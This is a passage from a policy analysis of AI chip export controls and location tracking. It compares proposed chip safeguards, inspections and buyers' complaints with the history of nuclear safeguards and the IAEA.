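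To compare costs, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different combinations of costs and detection rates, and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That is plausible, since a server can check thousands of chips automatically while an inspector has to travel to each site. The number of scenarios does not by itself make the finding reliable, because they all depend on the same model of how smugglers behave and what the checks can detect.

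Feldgoise says that ping-based location checks have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, which could deter some of it, though he thinks nobody can know how much.

The June text of the Chip Security Act would accept a company's own periodic statement that its chips are accounted for. The company would have to keep secure control of the chips, but its statement is not independent evidence. Under the CSET criteria, the government would need some way to check the statement.

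### What Nvidia requires of its customers

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for government audits. Nvidia will also continue to check at customers' sites that delivered products are still where they are allowed to be.

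The tool was initially optional. While it was still in development, Reuters reported that customers could install it as a software update (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). It was meant mainly for monitoring the performance of large numbers of chips, but it could also use signal delay to indicate which country they were in. It used the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data from other software on the machine and can help prove that a chip is genuine.

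Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The requirement applies to neoclouds but not to every foreign buyer, so a smuggler could buy through a reseller or another kind of company. The requirement should be more useful against a neocloud that imports chips openly and then quietly sends some on, because those chips would stop reporting or report from the wrong place.

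Nvidia sets its own terms as a seller, and it can relax them if customers object or a competitor offers easier ones. A statute would bind its competitors too. The company seems to have acted partly under pressure, since it made the announcement in the same month that Congress took up the chip bills again.

### Is chip tracking feasible and safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips and co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according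 to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

Foster has an interest in the answer, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but it fits what others have found. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on the company's H100 chips. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was already available (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). IAPS also found that software-only location verification would be feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be in place in about a year, which matches the June deadline.

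Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence largely settles whether the company can locate chips whose owners cooperate. But the association's criticism, "untested", still partly applies to smuggled chips. A smuggler physically has the chip, can afford to hire engineers, and may need to break the security of only one design to free thousands of chips. To address this problem, the bill would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale.

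Tech Policy Press argues that tracking is infeasible at scale for a different reason, which is that turning locations into useful intelligence would require vast infrastructure and close international cooperation. That is true if the aim is to learn who controls every chip and why. Checking whether chips are in a forbidden country requires much less, mainly enough servers in the right places and enough investigators to follow up failed checks.

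Security specialists worry that a tracking function could give attackers a way into the chip. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer warned more broadly that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any built-in backdoor or kill switch. The Action Fund replies that pings would need only a software update to existing systems and would add no hardware vulnerabilities. The software could still have flaws, but a program that answers a message with a signed reply does not need the power to stop the chip or read its data, so its makers can limit the damage an attacker could do through it. The central record of where every chip is and who uses it may be a more attractive target for spies.

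Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that American officials had discussed physical changes to chips as well as software. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. His 2025 plan included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. This function could make a smuggled chip useless, but an attacker who gained control of the function could shut down a legitimate customer's data centre.

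## Which parts of the nuclear precedent hold for chips?

Exported chips should be easier to count than nuclear material, because very few factories make them and each chip can have its own serial number. Safeguards would probably be harder to maintain after delivery, because a chip needs no fuel, its location reveals little about its use, and it usually belongs to a private company. Most of the conditions that allowed the United States to transfer its nuclear inspections to the IAEA are also missing for chips.

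| | Reactors and fuel | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Seven governments at the London talks of the 1970s; 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group now | One company makes most of the leading chips, with machines from one other |
| What a buyer must make to do without them | A few kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb | Tens of thousands of chips for a leading model |
| What inspectors must track | About 236,000 significant quantities | Millions of chips |
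| Physical evidence of use | Enrichment level, plutonium in spent fuel, traces in dust | Almost none |
| Who answers for the goods | The buyer's government | Usually a company |
| What the buyer needs after delivery | New fuel every year or two | Nothing essential |

### How long will buyers need their suppliers?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), but they accept that the chip supply chain is very concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from ASML of the Netherlands. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks this makes chips much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, since there is one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers. Brundage is counting countries with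 nuclear weapons rather than countries that sell reactors, but there are fewer chip suppliers than either. The United States still needs the Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese governments to cooperate, and in the nuclear case France alone held up the full-scope condition for years.

Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that this concentration is temporary, but for most buyers it may last a long time. One modest reactor can make enough plutonium for a bomb in a year, and North Korea built such a reactor itself. To replace imported chips, by contrast, a country would have to master the manufacturing process and run it on a large scale. China is the country most likely to manage this, and also the one an AI agreement would most need.

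*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to spread them widely. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The United States took eight years to get from its first reactor agreements to the first trilateral agreement, and its customers still needed American fuel at that point. It is hard to predict whether foreign buyers will still need American chips in 2034.

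### Counting chips and finding lost ones

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could check one another's compliance if a state were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They recommend following chips from the factory onwards, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors have watched factory gates before. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

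Chips also avoid the worst problem of nuclear accounting. At a reprocessing plant, a thief could hide small losses within the measurement error. Chips are whole items, like fuel assemblies, so the records should balance exactly.

The existing stock of chips is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips were already in use and that, as far as they knew, nobody tracked them centrally. A lost chip gives off no radiation and looks much like any other computer part. Governments might detect a secret data centre with more than 50,000 chips, perhaps from its electricity use. But several sites with about 5,000 chips each would be easier to hide, and together they might be able to train a large model.

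Private ownership makes tracking harder still. A government that signed a nuclear agreement was responsible for the reactors on its territory, but a chip exporter may have only a company's promise. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a gap in the January 2025 chip rule, since withdrawn. The rule let a company in most countries import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Anyone could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars, so a smuggler with 30 of them could have imported 51,000 chips in a year. In 1959, Western nuclear suppliers similarly feared that a buyer would combine small purchases of uranium from several sellers, but they knew which government they were dealing with.

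### What can a supplier withhold after delivery?

A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which gave the United States influence over its customers long after it sold them reactors. This influence lasted only while the buyer had no other fuel supplier, as the Tarapur dispute showed when France took over the fuel supply.

A chip keeps working without deliveries from its maker. The seller can refuse software updates, repairs and replacements, but the buyer can keep using the software it has and accept that some chips will fail. The more serious threat is to refuse the next generation of chips. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a buyer with just enough computing power to train a leading model today would, without new chips, have only a sixteenth of what it needed to train one in two years.

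The threat of losing access to new chips would matter to a company that wants to keep up with its competitors. It would do less to stop someone from building a particular dangerous system, because their existing chips would work as well as they did on delivery, and better algorithms would let them do more with those chips. A reactor, by contrast, stops producing both electricity and plutonium when it runs out of fuel.

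A supplier could recreate a reactor's need for fuel by selling chips that work at full speed only with a licence that the user must keep renewing. Burga lists such licences among the features that could qualify a chip for easier export terms. Ansari describes a design in which each chip has thousands of small security blocks with a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but nobody has yet built a working prototype. Burga would not rely on any of these mechanisms in chips sold to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them.

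Renewable licences would give the United States even more power than fuel did, since a reactor can run for months on the fuel it already has. Buyers might accept the licences more readily from an international regulator, which Scher and Thiergart mention as an option. They add that the regulator might then not need to know where the chips were. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an international stock of nuclear material had a similar attraction, but the United States sold most of the fuel itself.

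### Can inspectors tell what a chip is doing?

The location of a reactor or a chip does not prove that its use is permitted. At a reactor, inspectors can look for physical evidence of how it has been used. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that ran a chatbot. The paper proposes monitoring chips in real time instead.

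Researchers have suggested several substitutes for physical evidence:

- A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could run parts of it again to check the log. They would need a computer that both sides trusted with the secrets involved.
- Software could classify work from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training across ten types of model, but nobody has tested this systematically against operators who disguise their work.
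- A chip's owner could prove mathematically that a computation ran as declared without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which the proof took 803 seconds for each verification of a fairly small language model.
- Engineers could limit the data passing between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, which could answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a large training run.

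Limiting the speed of chips' connections resembles the early American rule that exported fuel could contain no more than 20 per cent uranium-235. Both limits restrict what the buyer can do between inspections, and inspectors can check both with instruments. The United States relaxed the enrichment limit in 1958, partly because it feared losing customers to Britain. A chip seller would face similar pressure to relax its limit, because customers also want fast connections for legitimate training.

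Even good monitoring of chips would miss the copying of trained models, a problem with no close nuclear equivalent. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can copy them almost for free, whereas every additional bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.

### Checking 300 chips out of 10,000

Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips, but its owner has secretly sold 100 of them. Inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that the first chip is there is 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, the chance that the second is there too is 9,899 in 9,999, and so on. Multiplying all 300 fractions gives a chance of about 4.7 per cent that every chip is there, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

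*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the general formula:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

Here n is the number of declared chips, k the number missing and m the number checked. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Missing from 10,000 | Chance of a gap among 300 checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
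|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 50 | 78% | About 580 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 500 | More than 99.9% | About 60 |

Sampling therefore finds large diversions reliably but often misses small ones. Inspectors would have to decide how many missing chips matter, as the IAEA did for plutonium. If they settled on 5,000 in a country with a million chips, checking about 600 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip when that many were gone. That many checks would be manageable, although the selected chips might be spread across dozens of cities.

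The calculation assumes that the declaration is complete, because undeclared chips cannot appear in the sample. It also assumes that inspectors can reach every chip they select, including those in a room rented by a bank or an army. If owners could refuse access without consequence, they could always claim that missing chips were in a closed room, so inspectors have to treat any selected chips they are not allowed to check as unaccounted for.

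In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker proposes that inspectors arrive at short notice and name the chips they want to see by unique identifier. With several days' warning, an owner could borrow chips from another site and forge their identifiers. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to forge than a printed serial number.

Replaced chips create false alarms if nobody updates the register. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), based on a large computing fleet, estimates that vendors replace 0.5 per cent of chips because of faults that factory tests missed. The rate for AI chips may differ, but at that rate 50 of the 10,000 chips would have been replaced. In a sample of 300 registered serial numbers, at least one would then be missing 78 per cent of the time, even if the data centre had diverted nothing.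 If it had also diverted 100 chips, the figure would be 99 per cent.

A single missing number is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. Inspectors would need to count the gaps and ask for evidence that each faulty chip went back to the vendor. They should also look for sites with unusually high failure rates, because an owner could report a smuggled chip as broken. American inspectors in the 1960s similarly checked for unusually large processing losses, which could hide diverted nuclear material.

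### Could chip inspections pass to an international body?

The IAEA could take over American inspections because several conditions came together in the early 1960s. They are mostly absent for chips.

| Condition | Nuclear inspections in the 1960s | Chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed rulebook | Small reactors from 1961, all sizes from 1964 | Researchers' drafts only |
| Trained inspectors | A small staff that practised on American reactors | No international staff |
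| A supplier willing to let go | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Buyers who preferred international inspectors | Japan, but few others | Some interest |
| A rival power's consent | The Soviet Union, from 1963 | No |

**The rulebook.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains detailed draft articles. For example, if inspectors could not be confident that chips were obeying the rules, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. No government has agreed to the draft. Belfield, who favours an international AI agency, notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and were later expanded. Negotiators could begin with a simple count of chips in the largest data centres.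 But they would have to work faster than the IAEA, which took nearly two years to produce its first rulebook, because AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate.

International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would be a serious problem for a body that had to judge what a model could do, but it matters less for counting chips, which a technician with a scanner could learn fairly quickly. An AI body could also copy the IAEA's early practice and train its staff in data centres that a willing government opened for the purpose. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and continuing budget constraints, so the agency has little capacity to spare.

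The United States gave up its nuclear inspections partly because other countries would trust the IAEA's findings more. That reason applies to chips only if the United States wants other governments to rely on the results. For now it aims to keep chips out of China and only needs to convince itself that it is succeeding, so the Chip Security Act would send information to the Commerce Department. If American policy shifted towards an agreement with China, the 1963 agreement with Japan would be a useful model, because it only suspended American inspection rights and let the United States regain them.

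In the 1960s, most nuclear buyers accepted international inspectors only because they needed American fuel. Chip buyers may be more willing. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set AI standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the countries. But their statement concerns the most capable models, and a government could support such a body without agreeing to let its inspectors into a data centre.

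China, the rival in this case as the Soviet Union was in the nuclear one, did not sign the September statement. Neither did the United States, Britain, France, Japan or India. Even if China changed its policy, as the Soviet Union did in 1963, much would be left to settle. The Soviet Union only had to stop opposing inspections in other countries, since IAEA safeguards did not apply to its own reactors. China would have to accept inspections of its own data centres, and probably of the factories where it makes its own chips. It would also need to be sure that no American company had hidden a back door in the tracking mechanism.

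An agreement between the United States and China might not need an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors were about ten times as common in multilateral treaties as in bilateral ones. The two governments could therefore begin with mutual inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and at a plant in Utah, and leave an international inspectorate for later. Other countries would then have to decide how far to trust the results.

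### Who draws on the IAEA, and are they right to?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of these also stress its limits. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies would fail. The supplier's power to withhold fuel is a good example of such a difference, since chips have no equivalent unless someone builds one.

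*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools separately. Krawec rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating, and rates inventories of the hardware in each data centre low because no international body exists to demand them.

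Krawec's ranking of the tools is almost the reverse of their importance in nuclear safeguards, where inventories are the foundation and open sources supplement them. The low rating for inventories is fair if the inventory has to be international. But before the IAEA had any inspection rules, the United States obtained inventories from its nuclear customers by making reports a condition of sale. It could do the same for chips, and an international body could take over the records later.

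Iranian dissidents exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment plants, and IAEA inspectors then investigated, as Wasil recounts. Some supporters give the agency too much credit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a vital role model and says that its monitoring uncovered the plants. The agency did better in North Korea in the 1990s, where it found discrepancies in the government's declarations. A chip inspectorate would probably depend on informants too, especially since hidden chips leave so little physical evidence.

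Brundage, who supports an "IAEA for AI", draws a different lesson from Iran. He wrote, while bombs were falling on the country, that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings and that this had not prevented the attack. Inspectors could establish how much uranium Iran was enriching but not whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. He expects a similar gap with AI. An agency might track the ten largest data centres but struggle with the top thousand, or not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, whereas a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours.

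Later events strengthen Brundage's case. He had treated the IAEA as largely having access, but the agency lost it in Iran when the crisis there grew worse. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said on 14 September 2026 that the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from the country. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, it had done no verification in Iran for more than six months, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

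Grossi is sceptical about global control of AI. He told RIA Novosti in July that it was almost impossible to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States together. He would prefer some common criteria and cooperation with the leading companies, like the IAEA's cooperation with Rosatom. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of dealing with private firms.

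Horowitz and Kahn, who make the broadest case against the nuclear framework, argue that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Their argument overstates how scarce nuclear material was. India made plutonium from its own uranium, and Pakistan and South Africa enriched uranium in their own plants. Suppliers still slowed some programmes without complete control, so incomplete control of chips is not a sufficient reason to give up on controlling them.

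Their other objections are stronger. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, but more computing power makes AI gradually more useful, so no number of chips marks the point of danger. The IAEA's threshold is partly a budget decision, but it at least starts from the amount of material in a bomb. They also note that if freely available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controlling the best chips will prevent less harm.

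The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns both sides against simple comparisons and rejects the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. India's "peaceful" explosion of 1974 and the IAEA's first rulebook, which left out large reactors, both support this. Negotiators could also draw a line for AI chips, perhaps by limiting how many an owner may connect for training. They would still have to find a way for inspectors to check that limit, whereas the instruments for measuring uranium already existed in the nuclear case.

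## Have chip buyers made the complaint that India made about reactors?

Several governments have complained that American chip rules treat them unequally, but India has not led these complaints as it led the opposition to nuclear safeguards. The strongest protest came from the European Union in January 2025, after the United States announced limits on chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members. Buyers outside China have objected mainly to limits on how many chips they can get and whom they may serve, and have said much less about tracking.

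### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and then divided buyers into three groups:

- Companies based in 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
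- About 120 countries, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the rest of the EU, had national quotas.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing, much stricter controls.

The bureau gave two criteria for the first group. The government had to have measures against diversion, and local companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its partners. The second criterion is closer to a test of alliance than of how well a country protects its chips, since a country could guard them perfectly and still fail it.

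India's quota was the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips until 2027, or 100,000 if it signed an agreement with the United States, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025). A company could get more by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to meet American standards for cybersecurity and physical security and keep its supply chain independent of China. The Indian think tank thought such approvals implausible without assurances between the two governments. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, concluded that a capped country would have to align its export policy with America's to get more computing power. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' move to full-scope safeguards, because the seller was asking for changes well beyond the goods it delivered.

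### How the capped countries responded

The European Commission objected the same day. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states among the 17 capped EU members. Members of the parliament argued that the tiers would divide the EU's single market, since a company could buy chips freely in Germany but not in Poland.

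In 1958, six European countries negotiated together through Euratom and won better nuclear terms than anyone else. The Diffusion Rule gave ten EU members better terms than the other members, so this time the complaint about favours for allies came from inside Europe.

India's first response was mild. An official quoted in Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?* called the rule "not an immediate crisis" and said India would raise it in its existing technology talks with the United States. The government was then buying only about 10,000 chips for its national AI programme. Business Standard described the limits as large compared with current use and suggested that India could qualify for more chips by stopping leaks of technology to Russia, China and Iran.

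Indian companies had more reason to worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a predominant view in India that the rule would obstruct American investment in Indian AI infrastructure and the development of AI models in India, both goals of a US–India technology initiative called TRUST. The quota counted computing power, so it would have covered only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The Indian company Reliance was planning a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia, which could run roughly 500,000 new chips if each needed two kilowatts, including cooling. That is nearly 30 times the quota, so the project would have depended on special authorisation. The rule also barred American cloud companies from placing more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one capped country.

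India objected that the Diffusion Rule was at odds with its partnership with the United States, whereas in the 1950s it had argued that inspection was unfair to all buyers. One reason for the change may be that India had no forum for a general argument this time. It had helped draft the IAEA's statute and could organise votes against the agency's inspection rules, but the United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone. India also hoped for better treatment as a partner, and campaigning on behalf of every country whose chip imports were capped might have put that at risk.

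The Gulf states made individual deals with the United States. In November 2025 the United States authorised large chip sales to one Emirati and one Saudi company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia had refused wider nuclear inspections for more than a decade. It could invite several countries to bid for its reactors, but it had far fewer places to buy leading AI chips. This may help explain why the chip conditions were easier to impose.

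### What replaced the tiers

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It completed the rescission only in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes protests from both industry and American allies before the announcement. It is hard to tell how much the allies' protests mattered, because Nvidia had also called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy.

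EU members tightened their own controls anyway. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that they had agreed on a joint declaration to control exports of AI processors, partly to build trust with the United States. Latvia's foreign minister was due to sign it on 22 May, after Washington had announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Europeans evidently objected more to being ranked than to having to prevent re-exports.

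India still lacked reliable access to chips after the quota ended. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* describes case-by-case decisions made without published criteria and approvals that took months instead of weeks. The bureau had lost a fifth of its staff in a year. The United States has called India a "Major Defense Partner" since 2016 but has never fully defined what India can expect in return. In 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed defence agreements in New Delhi without offering more chips. Earlier that month, President Trump had taken Nvidia's chief executive to a meeting with Xi Jinping to negotiate more chip sales to China.

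Some Indian companies are responding by writing software that can run on older or Indian-made chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had predicted this kind of gradual drift away from American control. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) argues that countries like India can turn such restrictions into a long-term advantage by building their own industries. India's nuclear history only partly supports this. India learned to build its own reactors, but in 2008 they were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium.

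### Southeast Asia and the rule of November 2026

The United States brought back a form of tiering on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia must now get a licence. The rule describes all five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Google can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The United States could reasonably reply that it can audit and punish American companies more easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

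Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the new rule. He also asked for clarification on how it applied to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements.

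Johari's main complaint was the practical one that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had asked the United States for the importers' names. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he wanted the names in order to enforce the American rules. While India had argued for less accounting in the 1950s, Malaysia was asking for more because the United States has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

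The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on the conditions Malaysia would accept. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia would accept an American condition on where American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia. It would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept the export condition if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry. Many buyers of American reactors accepted international inspectors in the 1960s for a similar reason, because they still needed American fuel.

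### Reactions to tracking

Nvidia's new tracking requirement applies only to cloud providers outside the United States. In the same announcement, Nvidia promised "first and best access" to its chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) had relayed a report that Southeast Asian cloud providers would have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. These are the conditions most like early nuclear safeguards, because the seller checks its foreign customers but not its domestic ones. So far they have caused little public protest from governments. But the requirement is only days old, and it applies to companies, which may not want to quarrel with their main supplier.

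China has objected most directly. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's suspicion may have been sincere, but it also suited the country's policy of replacing American chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese officials approved some imports on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips. They add that tighter checks can make a country more afraid of espionage and give it another reason to develop its own chip supply.

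### How closely do the complaints match?

| Complaint | Reactors | Chips | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal tiers | The NPT requires full-scope safeguards of all parties except five | The Diffusion Rule exempted 18 places and capped about 120 | Partial |
| Favours for allies | Euratom inspected itself | Ten EU members escaped the quotas; American companies in Malaysia escape the licence requirement | Close |
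| Checks only on customers | Early inspections covered the buyers' reactors | Nvidia requires tracking only outside the United States | Close, but few governments have complained |
| Terms changed after sale | A 1978 law put fuel for Tarapur in doubt | Existing data centres need a licence to keep serving large Chinese customers | Partial |
| Protection of a commercial lead | Nehru feared that rich countries would hold back poor ones | The bureau named American technological leadership as an aim | Close |

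The commercial complaint is stronger for chips than it was for reactors. Nuclear suppliers could say that inspections protected everyone from the spread of weapons, and there is little sign that they held back India's industry. The Diffusion Rule also had security aims, such as keeping advanced AI from hostile armed forces. But buyers did not have to guess at a commercial motive, because the bureau said openly that national security required the United States to keep its lead in the global AI industry.

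The rule of November 2026 changes terms after the sale. It gives data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (the threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 H100 chips) 90 days to get a licence. Operators that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute. The operators may have bought their chips and signed their contracts under different rules, so they have a grievance like India's over Tarapur. But India had a written American promise of fuel, and its power station could not run without deliveries. A data centre can keep running its chips, though it may lose customers and future supplies.

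The NPT divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and changing the groups would require amending the treaty. No treaty divides states this way for advanced chips, and the United States can move a country between chip tiers by publishing a rule. This makes the inequality less permanent but harder to plan around. The chip rules also lack the NPT's promise that the states allowed nuclear weapons will work towards disarmament, so buyers cannot accuse the United States of breaking a similar promise.

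### Remedies that nuclear history suggests

The American exception for Euratom caused lasting resentment, and the exemption for India led Pakistan to ask for the same treatment. These cases are good evidence that exceptions create grievances. The evidence that equal terms for all buyers would remove those grievances is weaker, because India rejected full-scope safeguards even when suppliers required them of nearly everyone else.

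For chips, the United States could publish a test that any country can pass, with criteria such as customs enforcement, records of chip owners and cooperation with investigations. The European declaration of May 2025 suggests that some buyers would adopt such standards willingly. Some countries would fail, so treatment would still be unequal, but Malaysia would know what it had to do to leave the higher-risk group.

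The remedy with the best support is for supplier countries to accept the same checks at home. The American offer to open civilian plants to the IAEA addressed West Germany's and Japan's commercial complaint fairly well for about a decade, but it never satisfied countries that objected to the nuclear powers' weapons.

The pending Chip Security Act would exempt chips in the United States from location checks. Extending the checks to large American data centres would weaken the complaint that only foreigners face them, and could also reveal chips smuggled out of the country. This extension should be easier to sustain than the nuclear offer, because automatic checks cost much less than inspectors' visits. American companies would probably object to the cost and to a central record of their chips. The government would also want to exclude military sites, so some inequality would remain.

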